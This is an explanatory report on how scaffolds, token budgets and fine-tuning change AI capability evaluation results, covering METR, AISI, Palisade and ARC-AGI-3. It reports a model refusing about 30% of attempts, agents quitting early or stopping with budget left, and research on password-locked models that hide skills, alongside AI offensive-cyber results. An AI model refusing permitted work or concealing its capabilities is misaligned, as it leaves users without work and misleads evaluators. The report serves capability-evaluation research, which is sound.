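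One model, which the institute calls B4, refused to engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, 95% of its messages were apologies for not being able to help. It usually entered the apology through the tool for submitting flags, so the software counted it as a wrong answer and prompted the model to continue. These attempts ran to about 800 messages each. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish these refusals from failed attempts to solve the task.

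Other models started the task and then gave up. They wrote that it was impossible, asked for help from a user who didn't exist, or told that user what to do next. One wrote a long resignation letter that began "My dearest friend". A model following the scaffold's instructions would have called a tool in nearly every message, but three of the models did so in fewer than 75% of theirs. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to high.

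Refusals lower a score more when they are concentrated on particular tasks than when they are spread at random. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts when it doesn't refuse. If it never refuses, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, that chance falls only to 78%. But if it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it scores zero on those tasks. The institute looked closely at ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 ran hardly any commands on seven of them. This suggests that at least some of its refusals were concentrated on particular tasks.

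The institute did not fix these faults and rerun the tests, so it could not say how many more tasks the models would have solved without them, though it thought B4 might have scored much higher. Using another language model to scan 90 of the transcripts for one type of fault cost about £30, so even a small team could afford to run this check.

### What METR could add to GPT-4

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much outside elicitation adds to a model that a developer has already trained to be useful. It put together 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web service, repairing a server and answering hard questions using a browser. METR used none of these tasks while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

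With a simple scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30% with the same kind of scaffold. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, along with a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%.

The last rise was not statistically significant. Both scores have a margin of error of about 6 points, so if we treat them as independent, the true gain could be from roughly zero to 16 points. OpenAI's training had a much clearer effect, comparable to replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

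METR gave reasons why its figures might be wrong in either direction. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% for that model may be too low. It also chose some types of task because a similar agent could solve a few of them, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. But METR had only limited access for fine-tuning, and few of its tasks tested dangerous abilities. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 less thoroughly on those abilities, leaving more for an outsider to improve.

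A badly chosen scaffold can also lower a score. METR tried two publicly available ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model.

### What happens when a second team takes the test?

METR was trying to improve on a competent set-up, but other teams have started from much worse ones. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break it. It couldn't write out any reasoning or run the program to test its answer. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this was unrealistically hard, since human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it. Their Project Naptime scaffold let the model read the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps.

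Better prompts, tools and surrounding software explain GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows. Glazunov and Brand also gave the model 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, and it scored only 20%, all of it partial credit. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 1% to 40% in a single attempt.

The scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 21% in 20 attempts with it and 19% without it. Smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence. They were also held back because the prompt didn't mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence with this information raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to 72%.

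Naptime's other headline result, a rise from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory errors, is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo scored the 76%, but its score in Meta's paper was 16%, not 24%. Many tasks also had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. Without that shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo scored 55% in 20 attempts with the scaffold, compared with 32% in as many attempts with the original prompt and better crash detection. In a single attempt, the scores were 32% and 26%. The shortcut had added 21 points with the scaffold and 10 without it, so better elicitation had made the faulty test more misleading.

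Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), of the AI safety group Palisade Research, reported a similar jump in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges on which earlier teams had scored 29%, 40% and 72%. The Palisade team reached 95% with fairly ordinary improvements. They had the model write down a thought before each action and make a plan partway through. They also installed the programs it kept trying to use, and allowed it more steps and five attempts.

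Those four scores are not directly comparable. For example, the 29% came from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0, and Palisade left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Palisade's own runs on the remaining 85 tasks give a fairer comparison.

| Set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 1 | 26 (31%) |
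| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| GPT-4o, Palisade's scaffold | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| GPT-4o with the newer o1-preview writing the plan, Palisade's scaffold | 5 | 81 (95%) |

Extra attempts account for part of the rise, but the newer model's plans added only two solved tasks. In a single attempt with the original scaffold, o1-preview solved 49 tasks by itself, so a tester who had just waited for a better model would still have missed much of what the final agent could do. Removing any one improvement from that agent reduced its 81 solved tasks by at most 8.

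The 95% may be slightly too high. Palisade scored its agent on the same tasks it had used to improve it, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, the agent got nine right, though seven of those tasks seemed easy enough to solve in a step or two. Even if we assume the final agent solved all nine and exclude them, it solved 72 of the other 76.

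### Does an open competition find what one team misses?

A second team may have the same blind spots as the first, so Palisade also offered prizes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests in March 2025 that admitted both AI agents and human teams. For the first, which had a prize fund of only $7,500, Palisade chose 20 challenges, expecting its own agent to solve only about half. That agent solved 14, while four of the seven AI agents solved 19.

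However, one of those four agents was Palisade's own second entry, the commercial coding tool Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests. Palisade could have found a better agent without outsiders by trying another product. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models and Palisade's first agent was built on OpenAI's, so we can't tell from the contest how much of the difference came from the software. More work on the agent also didn't guarantee a better score. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, CAI, and another had spent 17 hours, yet both solved 19 challenges, though CAI was active for only three hours of the two-day contest, according to *CAI* (2025).

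The second contest is better evidence for the value of competitions. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its software to do that. In METR's terms, this was a spurious failure. If Palisade had been the only entrant, the highest AI score would have been 8% instead of 32%.

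A competition works only if good teams enter. Palisade invited nine companies working on AI hacking tools to the first contest, and none accepted, although the makers of CAI, who had not been invited, asked to join. They were the only outside AI team in the second contest, so the 32% result depended on a single entrant.

Prizes also pay people to build better tools for attackers when the ability is dangerous, so a public contest on biological weapons would be hard to justify. And a developer can't enter an unreleased model without giving strangers access to it. In those cases, a second team under a confidentiality agreement seems better, though it will try fewer ideas than a crowd would.

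### Are commercial scaffolds better than simple ones?

By 2026, AI companies had put a lot of work into their coding agents, and some people suspected that METR's simple scaffolds made models look weaker than they were. METR tested this by comparing models' time horizons in the companies' agents and in its own scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the software then carries out the highest-rated one.

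Neither commercial product was clearly better. METR resampled its results many times to see how often the ranking changed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR also checked whether scoring errors or token limits had held the commercial products back. On tasks where the products had done much worse, it found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. Giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed the time horizon. METR had not tested GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit the Codex scaffold better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

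The transcripts suggest that the commercial products had no advantage partly because people mostly use them interactively and can catch their mistakes, while in METR's tests the model works alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for the user, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes ran a script that used up most of a limited number of queries without printing the results.

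This compared reasonably good scaffolds, so it doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant. Even the choice between simple scaffolds may matter. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

### Agents that stop too soon

An experiment published in June 2026 found a much larger effect on a more unusual task. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make another model write poems that a hidden judge, also a language model, would score highly. Opus could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting a limited number of poems for scoring. Giving Opus a better prompt and scaffold roughly doubled its final score at every limit the researchers tried.

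One of the main problems was that the agent stopped early, using a smaller share of its marks as its budget grew. The researchers tried telling it to keep working whenever it submitted an answer. In 13 of 15 runs with a budget of 10,000 marks, it eventually replied that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half the marks left on average. They also tried not letting it finish until it had used 95% of the marks, but then it wasted them by marking large batches of poems from prompts it had already tested.

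Handing the work to a fresh copy of the model was much more effective. Whenever the agent submitted an answer, the software ended its session and started a new one with the same files and a summary of the work so far instead of the long history. The new copy used more of the budget and reached higher scores. Frequently condensing a single agent's history also worked well.

The researchers told the agent in its prompt that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible, and gave it general advice about searching for ideas. When they switched to GPT-5.5 with a budget of 1,000 marks, the statement about learnability alone raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412 on their scale. A long instruction to try really hard didn't help, and neither did a manager agent that divided the work among other agents.

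The researchers knew the task was solvable, so it is reasonable to tell the model this in a capability test. Someone with a real problem often won't know whether it has a solution. But an attacker could still tell the model that it does, so a tester who leaves the statement out may underestimate what an attacker would get from the model.

### When the test discards the model's reasoning

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives an especially clear example of a set-up that hid an ability. It consists of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person.

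GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open mathematical problems and completed commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part.

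OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized material instead of deleting it, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Informal probing gave a better hint of this ability than the benchmark did. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had shown GPT-5.6 Sol winning a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training cutoff. He was using Codex, which keeps the model's reasoning. One win doesn't show how reliably the model could play, but it was a good reason to question such a low score on simpler-looking games.

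ARC Prize now reports results from both its standard set-up and an adapted one that uses the developer's own memory features. In its write-up *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two sets of results give very different impressions of the same model.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, adapted set-up | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
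| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At every effort level in the table, the adapted set-up cost 34% to 60% less than the standard one and scored far higher. With the adapted set-up at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels. On the standard set-up, longer reasoning seems to have partly made up for the lost memory, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

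The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% with the adapted set-up.

ARC Prize defends its standard set-up because it compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with it. The set-up is reasonable for ranking models, but it would suit a test of dangerous capabilities badly because it leaves out memory features that anyone who uses ChatGPT or Codex gets automatically.

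Other results suggest that software matters a lot on these games. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands scaffold, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. The company was promoting its product, though, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. In ARC Prize's open contest, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, using software that can run offline. But extra software doesn't always help. ARC Prize notes that one prize-winning entry scored highest in a run with all its extra machinery turned off.

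### Why do the 2026 results differ?

Much of the difference comes from the baselines. Both of METR's set-ups gave the model tools, a way to manage long tasks and a large budget. ARC Prize's standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning, Meta's earlier test withheld tools, and Palisade's agents lacked a way to reach other machines. Fixing such a fault can raise a score enormously, while refining a set-up without one usually adds much less.

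Changes in training help explain why a simple scaffold is now often good enough. Palisade improved GPT-4o most by having it write down a thought before each action, and reasoning models now do this without a special prompt. Developers also train models on long tasks with tools and reward them for succeeding, so on similar tasks the models have already learned much of what a clever scaffold would once have supplied. METR's 2024 experiment was an early sign of this, since OpenAI's training added far more than METR's software did.

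OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 fit this explanation but don't test it. The company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People therefore didn't have to guide the model through most of the work. But a single prompt can start very long and expensive reasoning, so the number of prompts doesn't show how much computation the results took. The other 90% or so of the problems may have been too hard for the model, or it may have needed another attempt or better software.

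A model may need more help with tasks unlike those in its training. Learning a hidden judge's taste in poetry is an unusual task, and an agent that stops at the first good-looking answer will do badly at it. But a model can also do well on unfamiliar tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games were designed to be unfamiliar, and Astra solved nearly all of them once the software handled its memory the way OpenAI had trained it to work, so the unfamiliar set-up had hurt its results more than the unfamiliarity of the games.

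It is risky to apply METR's reassuring result to dangerous capabilities in general, because developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on programming and much weaker ones to train them to plan a biological attack. A simple scaffold might therefore bring out most of a model's programming ability but much less of its ability to help with an attack. None of the 2026 comparisons tested this, because they used computer tasks, poems and games.

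Early stopping might also have affected METR's results. METR thought that telling the agents not to give up early could moderately improve their performance in Claude Code and Codex. A larger token budget doesn't rule this out, because an agent that submits early won't use the extra tokens. The next experiment is to run the handoff scaffold on METR's tasks with the same models. If the time horizons stayed the same, evaluators could rely on simple scaffolds for software work and spend more time on the subjects developers train for least.

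## How much does a larger computing budget add?

A good scaffold lets a model work for hours, but the tester still decides when to stop it, usually by setting a token budget. A small budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task let the best models handle cybersecurity tasks that take an expert roughly 14 hours, up from roughly two. But on a set of medical questions, giving models more than 600 times the usual budget barely changed their scores.

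### What a cap cuts off

An agent can use extra tokens to make one long attempt, in which it explores, makes mistakes and fixes them. It can also use them to make several short attempts, each starting from scratch, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

A token cap distorts results most on long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens to find the planted bug in one of the library's small programs, and 20 million to find a bug in a bank's payment system. With a cap of 5 million, it could find the library bug but would run out of tokens at most a quarter of the way through the bank's code. The test would record a failure, and a reader might conclude that the model can't handle large programs.

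For this reason, AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows the score at every budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks (self-contained hacking challenges), models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Some tasks took up to 50 million, and the latest models scored even higher with over 100 million.

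Each further gain takes more computing than the last. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, the success rates AISI measured rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, so each one adds about 5 percentage points. Gaining another 5 points would mean doubling the budget again, from 50 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

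### From two hours to 14

AISI normally caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens, although it knows this understates what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed cap makes models from different years comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons at an 80% success rate.

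When AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The token cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the 4.7-month estimate would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months, and horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the past year.

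The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In AISI's earlier account of the suite, the longest task took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The 14-hour horizon therefore probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks AISI tested. Most of the human times are also expert estimates, because AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks.

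### How many tokens does an hour of work take?

AISI studied 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, comparing the time each takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

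Suppose a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens. A 20-hour task would then need 2 million × 20^a tokens, which is about 16 million if a is 0.7 and 40 million if a is 1. AISI thinks a human expert would take about 20 hours to break into The Last Ones, a simulated company network. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is within the predicted range. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped every attempt before it used a tenth of that amount.

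The formula is only a rough guide, and AISI's rounded figures don't quite fit it. AISI says an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions. Starting from 2 million tokens for an hour, the formula gives only 26 to 80 million for a 40-hour week. Very long projects may use tokens less efficiently than the formula implies. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, for example, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

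New models can also need far fewer tokens than the formula predicts. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens. At 2 million tokens for the first hour, the formula predicts at least 8.6 million for an eight-hour task.

Running out of tokens can't be the only reason models fail long tasks. If it were, a budget 20 times larger should, by the formula, have made the time horizon at least 20 times longer, but the frontier horizon grew only sevenfold.

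The difficulty of a task for humans is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 coding tasks and found only a modest link between experts' difficulty ratings and agents' token use. About 7% of the tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A tester who sets each task's token cap based on how long it would take a human should therefore leave a generous margin.

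### Where a bigger budget stops helping

Cybersecurity might have been a special case, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covered seven benchmarks, including two of AISI's existing cyber tests. On the other five, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each made ten attempts at every task. The scaffold summarised the model's work when it grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the scaffold also told the model whether each answer was right.

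The table compares the largest budget that published tests typically use with the budget in this study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
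| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because published tests already allow large budgets, and the researchers less than doubled them. By contrast, AISI reports that raising the budget from only 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it comes from just 12 problems.

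HealthBench, by contrast, has a tiny typical budget, and even an enormous increase made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, whereas a model writing medical advice has no patient to examine. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that their scaffold may have suited these questions badly, or that the language model grading the answers may have missed improvements.

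A flat curve can also mean that the model stopped trying anything new. The software ended an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended at least 92% of attempts without feedback on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third ran out of tokens. On the narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so it is unknown how high their scores would go with a larger budget.

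On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers added 25 points when the software marked each one right or wrong, and 9 points when it didn't. A hacker naturally gets this kind of feedback, but someone asking a chemistry question usually doesn't, so a score with feedback can overstate how well the model would answer that person.

Readers of published scores often can't tell whether a token cap affected them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that describe a run of one of the five main benchmarks, and 42 didn't give a token budget.

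### One long attempt or ten short ones?

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one attempt using the full budget with ten attempts using a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it added only about 3 points.

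Splitting a token budget across shorter attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to reach an answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting helped once the total budget passed about 220,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the threshold was at least 23 million.

The biggest improvement from splitting was on HealthBench, where the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. This mostly reflects variation between answers, which is why it differs from the flat result in the table. Ten attempts are more likely than one to include an unusually good answer, and the test counted the best. A patient with ten different answers wouldn't know which to trust. Even within a single attempt, the models sometimes replaced a good medical answer with a worse one. So extra computation improved the best available answer, but not necessarily the one a user would end up with.

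For very long projects, it may be best to continue one session for a while and then start a new one. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on problems with no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly. At first, the agents typically improved faster by continuing a session than they would have by starting new ones. Later, their progress slowed enough that starting again would have been better.

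On one packing problem, this rule divided 100 million tokens into three sessions. The researchers reported the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings imply that the best of the three sessions would beat one long session about 82% of the time, and would beat the best of ten short sessions about 89% of the time. A tester who used the same number of tokens in one session or ten would probably have underestimated the agent.

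Liu and colleagues found that the agents' progress on programming-contest problems slowed within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

### Why do newer models gain more?

Until late 2025, a bigger budget rarely changed the result of a cyber test. According to AISI, many models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes, or planned badly over long periods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also reports that a much larger budget brought a negligible improvement for one of its models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

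A large budget is more useful to a model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an older model has a 20% chance of getting permanently stuck during each million tokens of work, and a newer model has a 2% chance. After 10 million tokens, 11% of the older model's attempts are still making progress, compared with 82% of the newer model's. After 50 million, the figures are almost zero and 36%. Raising the cap from 10 to 50 million tokens therefore helps the newer model a lot but the older one very little.

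The measured gains fit this explanation. McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks and found that newer models could solve more tasks on all of them, solved tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens per solution on only four. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

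A tester who keeps the same cap on computing budget for years may miss more of each new generation's capabilities. Better efficiency has the opposite effect. Mythos Preview could do eight-hour cyber tasks within the old cap, so a larger budget would have revealed nothing more on those tasks. The cap still hid some of the model's ability on longer tasks, but a test suite without such tasks won't show this.

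Not every test needs an enormous budget, however. For example, quadrupling the budget made almost no difference in METR's test of Claude Code. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test, beyond which a larger budget no longer helps a model reach harder tasks.

### A day inside a simulated network

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which an agent has to link many steps into one attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. With up to 100 million tokens per run, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Neither range had anybody defending it. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

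AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of those runs would probably have counted as failures.

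Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team responded to the intrusion. Some Windows security features were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on.

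The test could still understate what the models can do. AISI says a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more limited conclusion about one of the two models. It reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Irregular and AISI used different networks, so "hardened" may not mean the same thing in the two evaluations.

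### What does a thorough test cost?

Single attempts are fairly cheap. At its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from repeating them, since running 71 tasks five times each at $10 per run would cost $3,550 for one model.

Prices also differ widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token range run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. The price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through The Last Ones as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeating a run doesn't help if the model can't do one of the steps.

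Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $1 attempt works 1% of the time, each success costs $100 on average. If a $10 attempt works 25% of the time, each success costs $40. If a $30 attempt works 30% of the time, the cost per success is back to $100. An attacker who wants the cheapest success would choose the $10 attempts, but a tester looking for the most the model can do has to keep increasing the spending per attempt.

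Spending more seems to help attackers more reliably than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench's hacking challenges rose with the budget. On a test of investigating attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less than some of the models it beat.

### What can someone see from a chat window?

Suppose someone has 30 exchanges with a chatbot, each adding 1,500 tokens. The conversation contains only 45,000 tokens, but the model processes everything so far before each reply, and a token budget normally counts that repetition. By that measure the session uses about 700,000 tokens, a seventieth of AISI's 50 million. At 2 million tokens for an hour's work, that is enough for a task that takes a skilled person about 13 to 21 minutes. Long hidden reasoning would raise the total, but a few disappointing replies still can't show what the model would do with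 a whole day.

Chatbots and agents can give very different impressions of AI's hacking ability. In the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, even with a chatbot and up to eight hours. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge.

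The larger budget was only one of several changes. The models were newer, they could run commands themselves, and the researchers stepped in when a program froze. In at least one case, a model also built on another model's progress on the target, so the low cost may be a slight underestimate. To separate these effects, somebody would have to run the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges.

Cost does keep some people from seeing what the best models can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it listed only paid ChatGPT plans and its services for businesses and programmers, so users of the free version would have been judging a weaker model. Few people would spend $168 on one attempt out of curiosity, but that price would hardly deter a criminal group expecting to steal much more. In the follow-up, $20 was enough for the challenges, and the main obstacle left for a novice was installing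 Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues note that a chatbot can help with that.

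## How much does fine-tuning add, and can it reveal what prompting cannot?

Unlike a bigger computing budget, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can bring out abilities that no known prompt reaches. In experiments where researchers had deliberately hidden a skill, fine-tuning on a single worked example often recovered most of it. The gains were less even when OpenAI fine-tuned one of its own models to be as dangerous as possible. Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using a web browser, but hacking scores barely changed.

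### What further training can change

Suppose the model that looked for bugs in the library's programs fails on a new program. If it refused because the request resembled hacking, further training could stop it from refusing. If it can follow the date arithmetic but usually stops at the first suspicious line, a few examples of checking a program to the end could get it to continue. If the program is in a language absent from its training data, several thousand examples could teach it that language.

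Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing tasks or ending them early counts as elicitation, because the model could already do the work. Teaching it a language it didn't know makes it more capable, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence of what the original model could do. The distinction matters less when the weights are public, since an attacker can teach the model too.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. This definition covers what a chatbot's users could reach, but leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, which someone with the weights could also use. *On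 Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) has a broader definition that includes training. Under it, training is elicitation if it makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce, and creation if it extends the range of behaviour the model can produce.

### Is the skill hidden or missing?

A hidden skill and a missing one can both score zero before training, and both scores can rise afterwards. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much information the training had to put into the model. The researchers take the training examples in order and record how badly the model predicts each one before training on it. They then subtract how badly the finished model predicts the same example, and add up the differences:

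excess description length = Σ (surprise at example i before training on it − the finished model's surprise at example i)

A model that gives four options equal probability has a surprise of 2 bits at the right answer. Suppose training reduces this to 0.2 bits. If the drop comes after only four examples, the total surprise above that final level is 4 × 1.8, or about 7 bits. If it comes gradually over 1,000 examples, the total is about 900 bits. Seven bits are enough to pick one instruction out of 128, such as "answer as well as you can", but far too few to teach virology. A low total doesn't prove that the model had a hidden skill, though, because some new skills are very simple.

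Another check is to give the model many attempts at a problem before fine-tuning. If it succeeds once in 500 attempts on average, it has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000. If fine-tuning then raises its success rate to 60%, the training has made an existing ability more reliable. This check works badly for multiple-choice questions, because guessing often produces the right answer, and it can't rule out an ability that shows up once in a million attempts.

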